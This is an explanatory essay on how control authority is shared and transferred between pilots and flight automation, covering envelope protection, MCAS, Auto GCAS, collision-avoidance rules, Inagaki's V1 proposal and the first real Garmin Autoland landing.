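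The pilot and autopilot shared control differently at a geofence, a virtual boundary around permitted airspace. For about 25 seconds, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the boundary, but the autopilot's share of control was close to 100%, and the aircraft kept flying alongside it. By then, the geofence was almost a limit that the pilot could not cross. Even so, a pilot ended one of the other tests by taking over from the system.

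These results are strong evidence for the control method but weaker evidence about how pilots cope with it, because the pilots knew about the limits and were deliberately pushing against them. A pilot who reached a limit unexpectedly might not understand why the aircraft was responding to only part of her command.

Singletary and colleagues call the combination of pilot and software a "semi-autonomous system". Eraslan and colleagues use "semi-autonomous" for automation that flies alone until a person takes over. Only the first system mixes the pilot's commands with the software's, so a pilot can't tell from the word whether her stick has any effect at a given moment.

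When the automation's share of control can change, the automation may influence the measurements that determine that share. Some designs adjust the automation's influence according to how hard the pilot is working. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, measure this workload as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. If faulty automation pushes the nose the wrong way, the pilot's effort changes in response. The system then adjusts to that change and may keep admitting the faulty commands.

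Uzun and Yildiz solve this by running a model of the same pilot flying the same task without help, and taking the acceptable workload from that. The automation can't corrupt this baseline because it plays no part in it. The method also guarantees mathematically that switching the automation off is always an acceptable option. They tested it in a simulated F-16 with a mathematical model in place of the pilot, so it has yet to be tested with a real one. The method is right to focus on protecting the pilot's final authority, which is of little use if a fault can reduce it without the pilot noticing.

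### Priority rules and force in the stick

Many designs avoid mixing the pilot's and autopilot's commands by giving one of them priority. On an Airbus with the autopilot on, the sidesticks lock in the neutral position, according to the manual of the flight-simulation project FlyByWire. If a pilot pushes hard enough, the stick unlocks and the autopilot disengages. This is traded rather than combined control, because the aircraft switches directly from the autopilot's commands to the pilot's and never flies an average of them.

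Another solution, known as haptic shared control, is to combine the pilot's and the automation's inputs at the stick, before a command reaches the aircraft. The automation moves or pushes the same stick that the pilot is holding, so she can feel what it is doing and, as Eraslan and colleagues note, can override it by pushing harder. The stick has only one position at a time, and that position sets the command. If she is holding the stick 10 degrees left against a force to the right, the command is 10 degrees left.

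The pilot keeps final control only if the force is weak enough for her to overcome. It also has to be strong enough to notice, and people differ in how much force they like. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) describes software that learns each drone operator's preferences from demonstrations. The operator steers with a device that pushes back as the drone nears an obstacle. The main test used a simulated drone, and a small real drone flew only to show that the system worked.

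Force feedback lets the pilot feel a disagreement with the autopilot, which a hidden average of their commands doesn't. In the worked example, a pilot who commands 10 degrees left and sees the aircraft bank right may suspect a fault. If the stick had pushed to the right in her hand, she would at least know that something was opposing her and in which direction.

### When two pilots fly at once

Two human pilots can have the same difficulty. Each pilot on an Airbus has a separate sidestick, and the sticks don't move together. If both pilots use them at once, the aircraft responds to the algebraic sum of their inputs, according to AviationPros' *Fly-by-wire Primer*. If the captain moves hers halfway left and the first officer moves his fully right, the sum is halfway right, whereas averaging the inputs would give a quarter right. When both push the same way, the computer caps the total at one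 stick's full travel, according to FlyByWire's manual.

On an Airbus, each stick has a takeover button that immediately gives sole control to the pilot who presses it. The pilot can lock out the other stick completely by holding the button down for 30 seconds. If both pilots press, the last one to press and hold gets control. This is useful if one pilot has collapsed against a stick, but in a disagreement the captain can lose control to the first officer, because the computer has no way to take account of the captain's final authority in law.

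The main protection is therefore the spoken handover, "I have control". *Dual inputs*, by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes three events in which this failed on aircraft with conventional control columns or wheels, where many people had assumed that the problem didn't arise. The two pilots' controls on these aircraft are normally linked, but they are designed to separate if the pilots push against each other hard enough, so that a jam on one side doesn't disable both.

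In 2022, the co-pilot of an Air France Boeing 777 broke off an approach to Paris in cloud. The nose rose so fast that it surprised the captain, who pushed forward to lower it. Both pilots were on the controls for 53 seconds, and for 12 of those their columns were in different positions. When this happens, a 777 sets its control surfaces from the average of the two positions. This is the blending formula with a at 0.5 and a second human in place of the machine. The crew recovered and made another approach.

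The same year, an ATR 72 met wind shear while landing at Hiva Oa in French Polynesia. The captain began using the controls alongside the other pilot to prevent a hard landing, and both made inputs for around ten seconds, even after the captain called out that he was taking over. Once the controls separate on this type of aircraft, each pilot controls only the half of the elevator on his own side, and nobody can reconnect the controls in flight.

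The most serious of the three happened on the way into Sydney in 2014. The captain of another ATR 72 feared the aircraft was going too fast and took hold of the controls without saying so. The co-pilot didn't realise, and pushed the opposite way. The resulting manoeuvre overstressed the aircraft, badly damaged its tail and injured a member of the cabin crew.

BEA considers the spoken call fragile in fast-moving, stressful situations, and these aircraft, unlike Airbus aircraft, generally have no warning for simultaneous inputs. After the Paris event, the airline searched its flight data and found brief simultaneous inputs on about 0.4 per 1,000 flights by its 777s in 2022, similar to the rate of 0.44 for reported events on its Airbus fleet. Airbus crews reported more of the events, probably because the warning had alerted them.

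Helicopter engineers have tried to improve on the call. *Evaluation of Novel Concepts for Takeover Control using Electronically Coupled Sidesticks* (2018) notes that taking over the controls at low level can lead to a loss of control. The researchers linked two pilots' sticks electronically so that each pilot could feel the other's inputs. They then used a simulator to test different ways of breaking the link, including a priority button.

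In all three of the BEA's cases, the captain began as the monitoring pilot and reacted instinctively to what looked like immediate danger. A rule that depends on speaking first is weakest when pilots react this way. At Hiva Oa, the captain did speak, but his co-pilot's inputs still reached the aircraft.

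## Systems that can overrule the pilot

An aircraft's designers have usually decided in advance whether the pilot's or the machine's command prevails when the two conflict. Aviation law gives the captain final authority, but she can use it only if the aircraft responds to her. Four systems now in service handle this differently. Two limit or add to the pilot's commands, one takes over the controls to avoid the ground, and one issues instructions that take precedence over an air traffic controller's.

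### Hard limits and soft limits

Envelope protection, the software that keeps an aircraft within set limits, comes in two versions. On a fly-by-wire Airbus with all its computers working, the limits are hard, meaning the pilot cannot exceed them by pushing or pulling harder on the sidestick. If the pilot holds the sidestick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to at most 67 degrees. If she pulls it fully back, the computers raise the nose only until the wing is close to its maximum lift, and they limit the load on the aircraft to about 2.5 times its weight.

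The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by using more force. Past 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower angle, and near a stall the control column becomes harder to pull back.

An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick fully back at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Boeing's approach lets pilots exceed the limits in emergencies its engineers didn't foresee, when they might accept damage to the aircraft to avoid a collision. Supporters of soft limits often mention a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the load the designers had allowed for, and landed safely. But the 747 had rolled past the vertical on the way down, which a hard limit on bank might have prevented.

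Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer who has spent much of his career on this question, thinks designers may have been too reluctant to let machines act. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), he discusses a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots responded immediately to a ground warning and applied full thrust, but they had left the speed brakes extended from the descent. He argues that software could have retracted the brakes and prevented the crash, since it's hard to imagine why any pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together.

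Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare hard and soft protection mathematically. (They begin by calling many current systems "semi-autonomous", although people are usually assumed to be in command of them.) Their example is a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car is coming up behind. Hard protection ignores the steering wheel for a while. Soft protection makes the wheel stiffer, and the driver can push through it. The chances of preventing an accident are

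hard protection: d × s

soft protection: d × s × b

where d is the chance that the computer detects the lane change, s is the chance that it recognises the danger, and b is the chance that the driver gives up on feeling the resistance. Suppose d is 0.9, s is 0.95 and b is 0.8. Hard protection then prevents 85.5% of the accidents and soft protection 68.4%.

The computer can also mistake a safe lane change for a dangerous one. If it does this 2% of the time, either kind of protection will wrongly resist 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of safe lane changes. Because most lane changes are safe, wrong blocks can outnumber right ones. If one in 100 is dangerous, in 100,000 lane changes hard protection would rightly block 855 and wrongly block 1,782. Hard protection may still be worthwhile in a car, because a driver who misses a lane change usually loses very little. An airliner seldom gets near its limits on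 an ordinary flight, so wrong blocks should be much rarer, but one at the wrong moment could kill everybody on board.

Drivers in a simulator readily accepted automatic emergency braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do something they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do.

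Airbus flight computers have occasionally overruled pilots by mistake. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing away from Bilbao. Because their readings matched, the computers disregarded the third sensor, which was correct. As the aircraft climbed, the software calculated that it was about to stall and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost several thousand feet before the crew levelled off by holding the stick well back. They later restored normal handling by switching off one of the units that supplied the false data. A pilot can get past an Airbus limit, but only by knowing which part of the system behind it to disable.

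### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to make the control column feel heavier near a stall and in some tight turns. According to the FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft's return to service, the MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In those conditions, the engines made the column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer to "trim" the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant force on the column.

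The original design worked like this:

1. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, the flight computer read the wing's angle from a single sensor. MCAS started if the angle exceeded a threshold.
2. MCAS turned the stabilizer to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees a second. At low speed it could move it by 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds.
3. Either pilot could interrupt by pressing the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which moved the stabilizer back.
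4. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS began another nose-down command five seconds later.

If the sensor was working, the measured angle would soon fall and MCAS would stop. But if the sensor was stuck on a high reading, the pilot's own correction reset MCAS, allowing it to act again. Each command also moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, so incomplete corrections added up. If a pilot undid only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees out of place after four rounds. Repeated commands could move it so far that the crew couldn't hold the nose up with the elevator.

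The crew could stop this by setting two cut-out switches on the centre console, which disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. The Lion Air crew who flew the same aircraft on the flight before the first accident did so and landed at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no knowledge of the problem could work out what was happening and deal with it using existing procedures.

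The aircraft's next flight, Lion Air flight 610, crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and nobody had detected the error. Indonesian investigators found that the captain had countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switch. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches. Boeing's manuals had not described MCAS, and according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light.

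After the first accident, the FAA ordered airlines to tell crews about the cut-out procedure, so the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information. On 10 March 2019, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, they set the switches to disconnect the motor. They still had to bring the nose up, and could now move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer reported that this wasn't working. By then the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed, which greatly increases the force needed to turn the wheel. The crew appear to have switched the motor back on. They briefly trimmed the nose up, but about five seconds later MCAS commanded nose-down again. The aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

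The FAA later had Boeing measure the forces on the hand wheel and found them acceptable up to the maximum operating speed. This is consistent with the Ethiopian crew's report, since they were flying faster than that.

Both crews formally had final authority over MCAS, because they could override it with one switch and disable it with two others. But after an override, MCAS would issue its next command five seconds later, and disabling it helped only if they did it early enough. A pilot's final authority over a system can therefore depend on recognising what it is doing in time to correct the result.

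Boeing's redesign made the pilots' job easier mostly by reducing what MCAS can do:

- The software now compares two sensors and doesn't activate MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- MCAS can act only once each time the wing's angle becomes too high. Using the trim switch pauses the command but no longer allows a new one.
- MCAS has to stop while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.
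- The two flight computers check each other's stabilizer commands and can shut down a wrong one.

Boeing also changed the warning that tells pilots when the sensors disagree so that it works on every aircraft. Previously it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. The FAA required that safety after any foreseeable stabilizer failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This was a substantial change from its conclusion after the first accident, which relied on the crew finding the right procedure in time.

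### A manoeuvre at the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take control of a fighter from its pilot. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that instant, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It intervenes only when the path is about to touch the ground, rolling the wings level and pulling up.

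Suppose a jet is descending at 500 feet a second and would need 1,500 feet to pull out. The engineers add a margin of 200 feet, so the system takes over only when the jet is 1,700 feet above the ground. At 2,200 feet, the pilot still has one second to start her own recovery.

The Air Force leaves the intervention so late because fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. One requirement from Air Combat Command, which runs much of the Air Force's fighter fleet, is that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions".

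In Inagaki's description, the computer first gives a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot responds with a vigorous manoeuvre, the computer does nothing more, and if she doesn't respond, it flies the recovery. He puts this at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a machine acts unless somebody vetoes it in the time allowed. The trade website Defence Blog reports that the pilot also has an override, so she can in principle refuse the recovery, although the system has left her very little time.

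*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated official summary from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, but it is a news report, and the two counts may cover different periods. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the same laboratory, attributes a quarter of aircraft losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

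In many of these rescues, the pilot was unable to disagree with the software. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada, about six months apart, from the force of their own manoeuvres. The software recovered both aircraft, but neither pilot was giving a command at the time, so it would be odd to say that it overruled them. A better example of overruling is the F-22 pilot in the EurAsian Times report, who was conscious but disoriented and had lost control of his aircraft over Alaska in June 2020.

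Auto GCAS fits Inagaki and Sheridan's suggestion about what people will accept. It does something the pilot has failed to do, and it seldom blocks anything the pilot intends, because hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground. Envelope protection is more likely to block a pilot's deliberate action.

### Orders that outrank the controller

An airliner's collision avoidance system normally advises the pilot, who keeps control of the aircraft. But since an accident over Überlingen, in southern Germany, the rules have made clear that this advice takes precedence over an air traffic controller's instructions.

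On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet:

1. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued their own advice. The Tupolev was to climb and the 757 was to descend.
3. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend. They carried on, and the controller, who didn't know about the automatic advice, repeated his instruction.
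4. The 757's crew followed their system and descended too. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, and all 71 people on board them died.

German investigators blamed the controller's late warning and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the system's advice. They also found that the international rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO changed its procedures afterwards. Pilots must now follow the system's advice even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports following it, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

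Collision-avoidance systems are given priority partly because they react quickly, but also because they coordinate. The systems on the two aircraft communicate, so that one issues an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. This works only if both crews comply. A controller's instruction that is sensible by itself can still send both aircraft the same way, as happened over Überlingen.

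The pilot can still refuse the manoeuvre. Inagaki writes that pilots should start it within five seconds but may disregard advice they are certain is wrong. On some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, but the pilot can disconnect it. The change after Überlingen therefore took authority from the controller more than from the captain. It settled which instruction captains should follow when two conflict, which they hardly ever have time to work out in the cockpit.

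### Inagaki's argument for moving the last word

Many engineers accept the principle of human-centred automation, under which a person should always have final authority over the machine. Inagaki thinks this is usually right but shouldn't be absolute. His best-known example is an engine failure during take-off.

As an airliner accelerates along the runway, it reaches a speed called V1. US law, as the pilots' website Code7700 quotes it, defines V1 as the maximum speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop the aircraft within the distance available. V1 is also the minimum speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine and still take off safely. Under the standard rule, the pilot stops if an engine fails below V1, and takes off and returns to land if it fails above V1.

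But the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, understand it, choose a response and start to act. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki built a probabilistic model of the decision, in which the pilot may hesitate and the harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. He compared the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer does.

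This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method, with losses on an arbitrary scale. Suppose one alert in ten is false. The computer always stops the aircraft if it gets an alert before V1, so one in ten of its stops is needless. The pilot correctly identifies nine alerts in ten, but hesitates over the tenth and brakes late.

| | Far below V1 | In between | Almost at V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
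| Loss from a needless stop | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Loss from a late stop | 2 | 7 | 100 |
| Expected loss if the computer decides | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

At low speed there is plenty of runway left, so a short hesitation does little harm and the pilot's better judgement is worth waiting for. Near V1, a late stop may send the aircraft off the end of the runway, and the computer's readiness to act matters more than its mistakes. In general, the computer should decide if

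(chance of hesitation) × (loss from a late stop) > (chance of a false alert) × (loss from a needless stop)

Inagaki also concludes that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below V1, and that the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation.

The result depends on how often pilots hesitate. If better training reduced hesitation near V1 from one alert in ten to one in 200, the pilot's expected loss in the last column would fall to 0.5, and she should keep the decision. Inagaki also considered helping the pilot decide instead of replacing her. Cockpits display "Engine failure", which she has to translate into "stop" or "go" according to her speed, and he proposed displaying "stop" or "go" directly. In experiments he ran with two colleagues, however, decisions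 were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could move between person and machine.

Other research that Inagaki reviews has mixed results. In one laboratory study, people managed their other tasks more efficiently if they could choose when to switch on the automation. In another, having that choice was less beneficial if their workload rose suddenly, and in a third, tired participants were less likely to use automation when they should have. A person under heavy pressure has little attention left for deciding whether to ask for help, and few situations in flying put a pilot under more pressure than an engine failure near V1.

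Airlines haven't adopted Inagaki's proposal. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *The Aborted Takeoff Decision* (2025) states that the pilot in command has final authority over abandoning a take-off. It also lists other reasons for stopping at high speed, including fire, wind shear warnings, and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. Engine sensors can't reliably detect the last of these. A computer that controlled the decision would need information about all of them, or it would have to leave some of them to the pilot.

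### When authority moves without warning

The strongest objection to Inagaki is that a pilot may not know who has authority at a given moment. Suppose authority passes to the computer at 125 knots. An alert sounds at 126, the pilot judges it to be false and keeps the thrust on, and the brakes come on automatically. If she can't override them, she may waste the next second trying to. If she can, the aircraft may slow down and then accelerate again with too little runway left to take off or stop. Near V1, a late override could be worse than stopping or continuing, so the computer would need either full authority over that decision or none.

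Inagaki points out that two conditions may look almost the same to a pilot when only one of them triggers the automation, and she will then be surprised by what it does. He also describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in which the pilot had accidentally selected the autopilot's go-around mode during the approach. The pilot wanted to land and pushed the nose down. The autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and corrected for it, so he pushed harder. He knew which mode the autopilot was in, but he didn't follow the procedure for cancelling it. Even a pilot who knows that the autopilot is opposing her inputs may not be able to regain authority.

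A pilot may also stop trusting automation that can take authority from her. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) describe such automation as necessary for safety but say it isn't obvious whether people will accept it.

The objection is weaker if authority changes at a point the pilot knows in advance. Crews already call out V1 during take-off, and they could also call out a slightly lower speed at which the computer takes over the decision. The objection is stronger in the middle of Inagaki's range, where authority would depend on several conditions at once and no crew could calculate the result while accelerating down a runway. Using a fixed speed would lose some of the theoretical benefit, but the pilot would know whether she or the computer was responsible for the decision.

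### Autonomy in an aircraft that has a captain

If strict autonomy means that nobody can intervene, a single function can be strictly autonomous on an aircraft that pilots otherwise control. AIA's remark that pilots can't disable some functions of the newest airliners suggests the same. The table shows whether anyone can intervene in each of the systems above.

| Function | Can anyone on board overrule it? | Strictly autonomous? |
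|---|---|---|
| Airbus limits | Not with the stick, but the crew can disable the system behind them | Nearly |
| Boeing 777 limits | Yes, by pushing harder | No |
| MCAS | Yes, with the trim or cut-out switches | No |
| Auto GCAS | Yes, if the pilot is conscious and quick | Only while she can't act |
| Collision avoidance advice | Yes, because the pilot can refuse it | No |
| Inagaki's computer near V1 (a proposal) | No, if the designers allow no veto | Yes |

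When the pilot passes out, Auto GCAS resembles a drone that has lost its link, because nobody can intervene. The software is the same as when the pilot was conscious and could stop the recovery.

Among the systems in service, the Airbus limits come closest to strict autonomy, but they involve very little decision-making because the software applies a rule that engineers wrote years before. Yarsley would not call this autonomy, because he requires a system to make decisions as well as to be free from interference. Inagaki's computer would meet both requirements for a few seconds, since it would choose between stopping and taking off and nobody could reverse its choice, but the captain would still be responsible for the flight.

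Auto GCAS is a problem for Yarsley's claim that designers can't add autonomy to an existing aircraft. The F-16 first flew in the 1970s, and the Air Force Research Laboratory describes Auto GCAS as a software update. The Air Force could make the system strictly autonomous by removing the override, which would be a much smaller job than designing a new fighter. Yarsley could answer that he was writing about whole aircraft, and that an F-16 with a pilot in it would still not be autonomous. That is fair, but it limits his claim to aircraft in which one system controls everything. Without the override, the F-16's pilot would have no say over the pull-up but would still be in charge of the rest of the flight.

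## An automatic landing with two conscious pilots on board

Auto GCAS flies a fighter for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, can choose an airport, fly there, land and stop on the runway. Garmin, an avionics company, designed it for when the pilot is no longer fit to fly. By Garmin's count, more than 2,500 aircraft now have it (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

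Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver, Colorado. The aircraft, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200, broadcast a radio message that its pilot was incapacitated. Its operator says both pilots on board were conscious and chose to leave the system on.

### How Autoland works

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start by itself after a loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight or a long period without pilot input, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024). On a King Air, a message appears if nobody has touched a Garmin button for 20 minutes (King Air Magazine, 2023). After another minute, the message turns amber and a chime sounds. If nobody reacts within 30 seconds, Autoland begins.

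A loss of pressure leads to Autoland in stages:

1. The autopilot begins an emergency descent. By default, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and goes down to 15,000 feet, where the air contains more oxygen.
2. If nobody has cancelled the descent by the time it ends, the system prepares to start Autoland. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it first checks whether the pilot responds.
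3. A delay of about two minutes gives the people on board a chance to cancel.
4. Autoland sends a distress call and normally flies straight for 25 seconds, so that controllers can move other traffic. Then it turns towards the airport it has chosen.

This is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the human has a limited time to veto the automation's action. Autoland can't examine the pilots and relies on their lack of response, so it can't distinguish two pilots who are content to let it continue from two who have passed out.

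To find a runway, Autoland searches within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. It considers only airports with a published satellite-guided approach. Twin & Turbine (2023) describes how the software scores each runway on several factors, such as weather and fuel, and gives each factor a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that length has a weight of 3 and wind a weight of 2. Runway A scores 9 for length and 4 for wind, and runway B scores 7 and 8:

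A: 3 × 9 + 2 × 4 = 35

B: 3 × 7 + 2 × 8 = 37

Autoland would choose B. If the engineers had given wind a weight of 1, A would have won by 31 to 29.

On the way, Autoland operates the flight controls and engines, and turns on the de-icing equipment if it is cold enough for ice. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. If the weather at its chosen airport becomes too bad, it selects another, according to Franklin's EASA article *Emergency Autoland* (2021). A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key once, according to Garmin's (2023) announcement of the King Air version.

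Autoland can't follow a controller's instructions and doesn't detect other aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority also warns that autoland won't fly the manoeuvres a collision avoidance system advises or break off a landing if something is blocking the runway.

### The flight of 20 December

Most of the times below come from AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*, which draws on tracking data and recordings of the tower's radio frequency. *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes the fullest statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The FAA's brief statement appears in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

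| Local time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:43 pm | The King Air leaves Aspen, with two pilots and no passengers | AOPA; operator |
| Not given | It loses cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks | Operator |
| Not given | The emergency descent and Autoland engage automatically | Operator |
| 2:05 pm | The tower tells another pilot to stay clear because of an emergency. The King Air is level at 18,000 feet, about 25 nautical miles away | AOPA |
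| About 2:11 pm | An automated voice tells the tower "pilot incapacitation" and forecasts a landing in 19 minutes | AOPA |
| About 2:20 pm | The King Air lands at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport | FAA, in AvBrief |

The aircraft levelled off at 18,000 feet, although the emergency descent normally ends at 15,000. The mountains below or a different height set by the manufacturer might explain this, but neither the operator nor Garmin has publicly done so. The King Air also landed about ten minutes earlier than the automated voice had announced, unless one of the published times is wrong.

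Garmin and the FAA confirm that Autoland engaged, and the recordings show what it broadcast. Video from the fire service shows two people who had left the aircraft on their own, and neither needed treatment. It is less certain that both pilots stayed conscious throughout, deliberately left Autoland on and were ready to take over, because only the operator has said so.

Some independent evidence supports parts of the operator's account. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, told Thurber that he heard a pilot on the emergency frequency report a loss of cabin pressure, in a voice that sounded as if it came through an oxygen mask. When the King Air left for Oklahoma City the next day, it flew at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without cabin pressure. So the cabin probably did lose pressure, and at least one pilot was conscious for part of the descent. Neither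 piece of evidence shows why the pilots left Autoland on.

Press accounts differ on what triggered the system. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* attributes the activation to both the loss of pressure and the controllers' failure to reach the pilots. This may come from the FAA's statement, which mentions the pilot's loss of communication and then Autoland's activation, without specifying who or what activated it. But the FAA didn't say that the loss of communication caused the activation, and loss of contact isn't among the triggers that Garmin and the regulators describe.

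The operator's explanation, that the system engaged because cabin pressure had fallen too low, fits the design much better. Garmin has not publicly confirmed the trigger, though its spokeswoman later said that "the system performed as expected", according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). In December 2025, the FAA said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, was still deciding whether to investigate.

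### Who was in charge of the King Air

Autoland moved the controls. Nobody disputes this, and it applies to the engines, flaps, landing gear and brakes as well as the control surfaces.

Autoland also selected the runway, using weights Garmin's engineers had set years earlier. The pilots could have rejected the selection, but they may have had no reason to. AvBrief describes the flight as going from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan. If that was the original plan, the software selected the airport the pilots were already flying to.

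According to the operator, the pilots decided whether they or the machine should land the aircraft. They were in cloud and icing conditions above mountains, and they didn't know why the pressure had failed. The operator also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. The pilots couldn't choose a runway themselves and leave Autoland to fly the approach. If they cancelled it, they could presumably have gone back to the ordinary autopilot, but they would have had to plan the rest of the flight while wearing masks. SlashGear reported in its headline that the aircraft landed "Without Any Pilot Involvement", which is true of the physical flying but overlooks the pilots' decision.

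The pilots had final authority, since either of them could have cancelled Autoland with one press of a button. The controllers could not cancel it. About a minute before the landing, the tower told the King Air, "If you can hear me, any runway, cleared to land", but Autoland had already selected a runway and would have landed there without permission.

It is harder to establish who was supervising. The operator says that the pilots monitored the system and were prepared to resume manual control if it malfunctioned, which is supervision in the full sense. Franklin writes that pilots shouldn't use Autoland when they are fully capable of landing the aircraft themselves. These pilots had some reason to doubt that they were fully capable, because a shortage of oxygen can affect people's judgement without their noticing. The same doubt applies to their supervision, because they couldn't be sure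 they would notice if Autoland flew the approach badly.

The pilot in command remained accountable for the flight. The operator in effect accepted this when it defended the decision as the pilots' use of their emergency authority under US rules, instead of attributing it to Garmin's software.

Autoland therefore chose the runway and flew the aircraft, while the pilots kept final authority and responsibility. If the operator's account is right, they also supervised the system.

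### Three verdicts on the same landing

Autoland meets the part of Yarsley's definition that ordinary autopilots fail, because it decides where to go and can plan a route around bad weather. But Yarsley also requires that nobody be able to take over. The King Air had two pilots, two sets of controls and a disconnect button, so he would say it wasn't autonomous.

Newman would agree if the pilots were supervising, but not if they had stopped watching. ICAO's definitions formally cover only aircraft without a pilot on board, which excludes the King Air, but their tests are easy to use here. The table gives the verdicts for the operator's account and two hypothetical versions of the flight.

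| Was it autonomous? | Pilots awake, watching and ready (operator's account) | Pilots awake but not watching | Both pilots unconscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarsley | No | No | Unclear |
| Newman | No | Yes | Yes |
| ICAO's test for an aircraft: does it allow intervention? | No | No | Unclear |
| ICAO's test for an operation: does a pilot intervene? | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |

In the first column, Yarsley and Newman agree, but ICAO's two tests conflict. The tests also conflicted for the survey drone whose pilot watched it and never needed to intervene.

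Yarsley and Newman disagree in the middle column, as they did over the delivery drone whose operator went to lunch. Newman's answer is harder to check for the real flight, because the only public evidence of what the pilots were doing, and were willing to do, is the aircraft operator's statement.

The last column is the case Garmin designed Autoland for, and it is difficult for Yarsley to classify. With both pilots unconscious and nobody else on board, no one can take authority away from the software, which is his reason for calling something autonomous. But the King Air still has a cockpit, and he insists that an autonomous aircraft has none. He could say that authority must be secure "at any time" and that a pilot might wake up. The King Air would then fail his test even if both pilots stayed unconscious until it landed.

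The real flight also raises a difficulty for Newman's idea that users grant autonomy out of trust. According to the operator, the King Air's pilots trusted Autoland enough to let it land them in bad weather, and they kept overseeing it. Newman would have to say that they hadn't granted it autonomy, although they had given it every remaining task in the flight.

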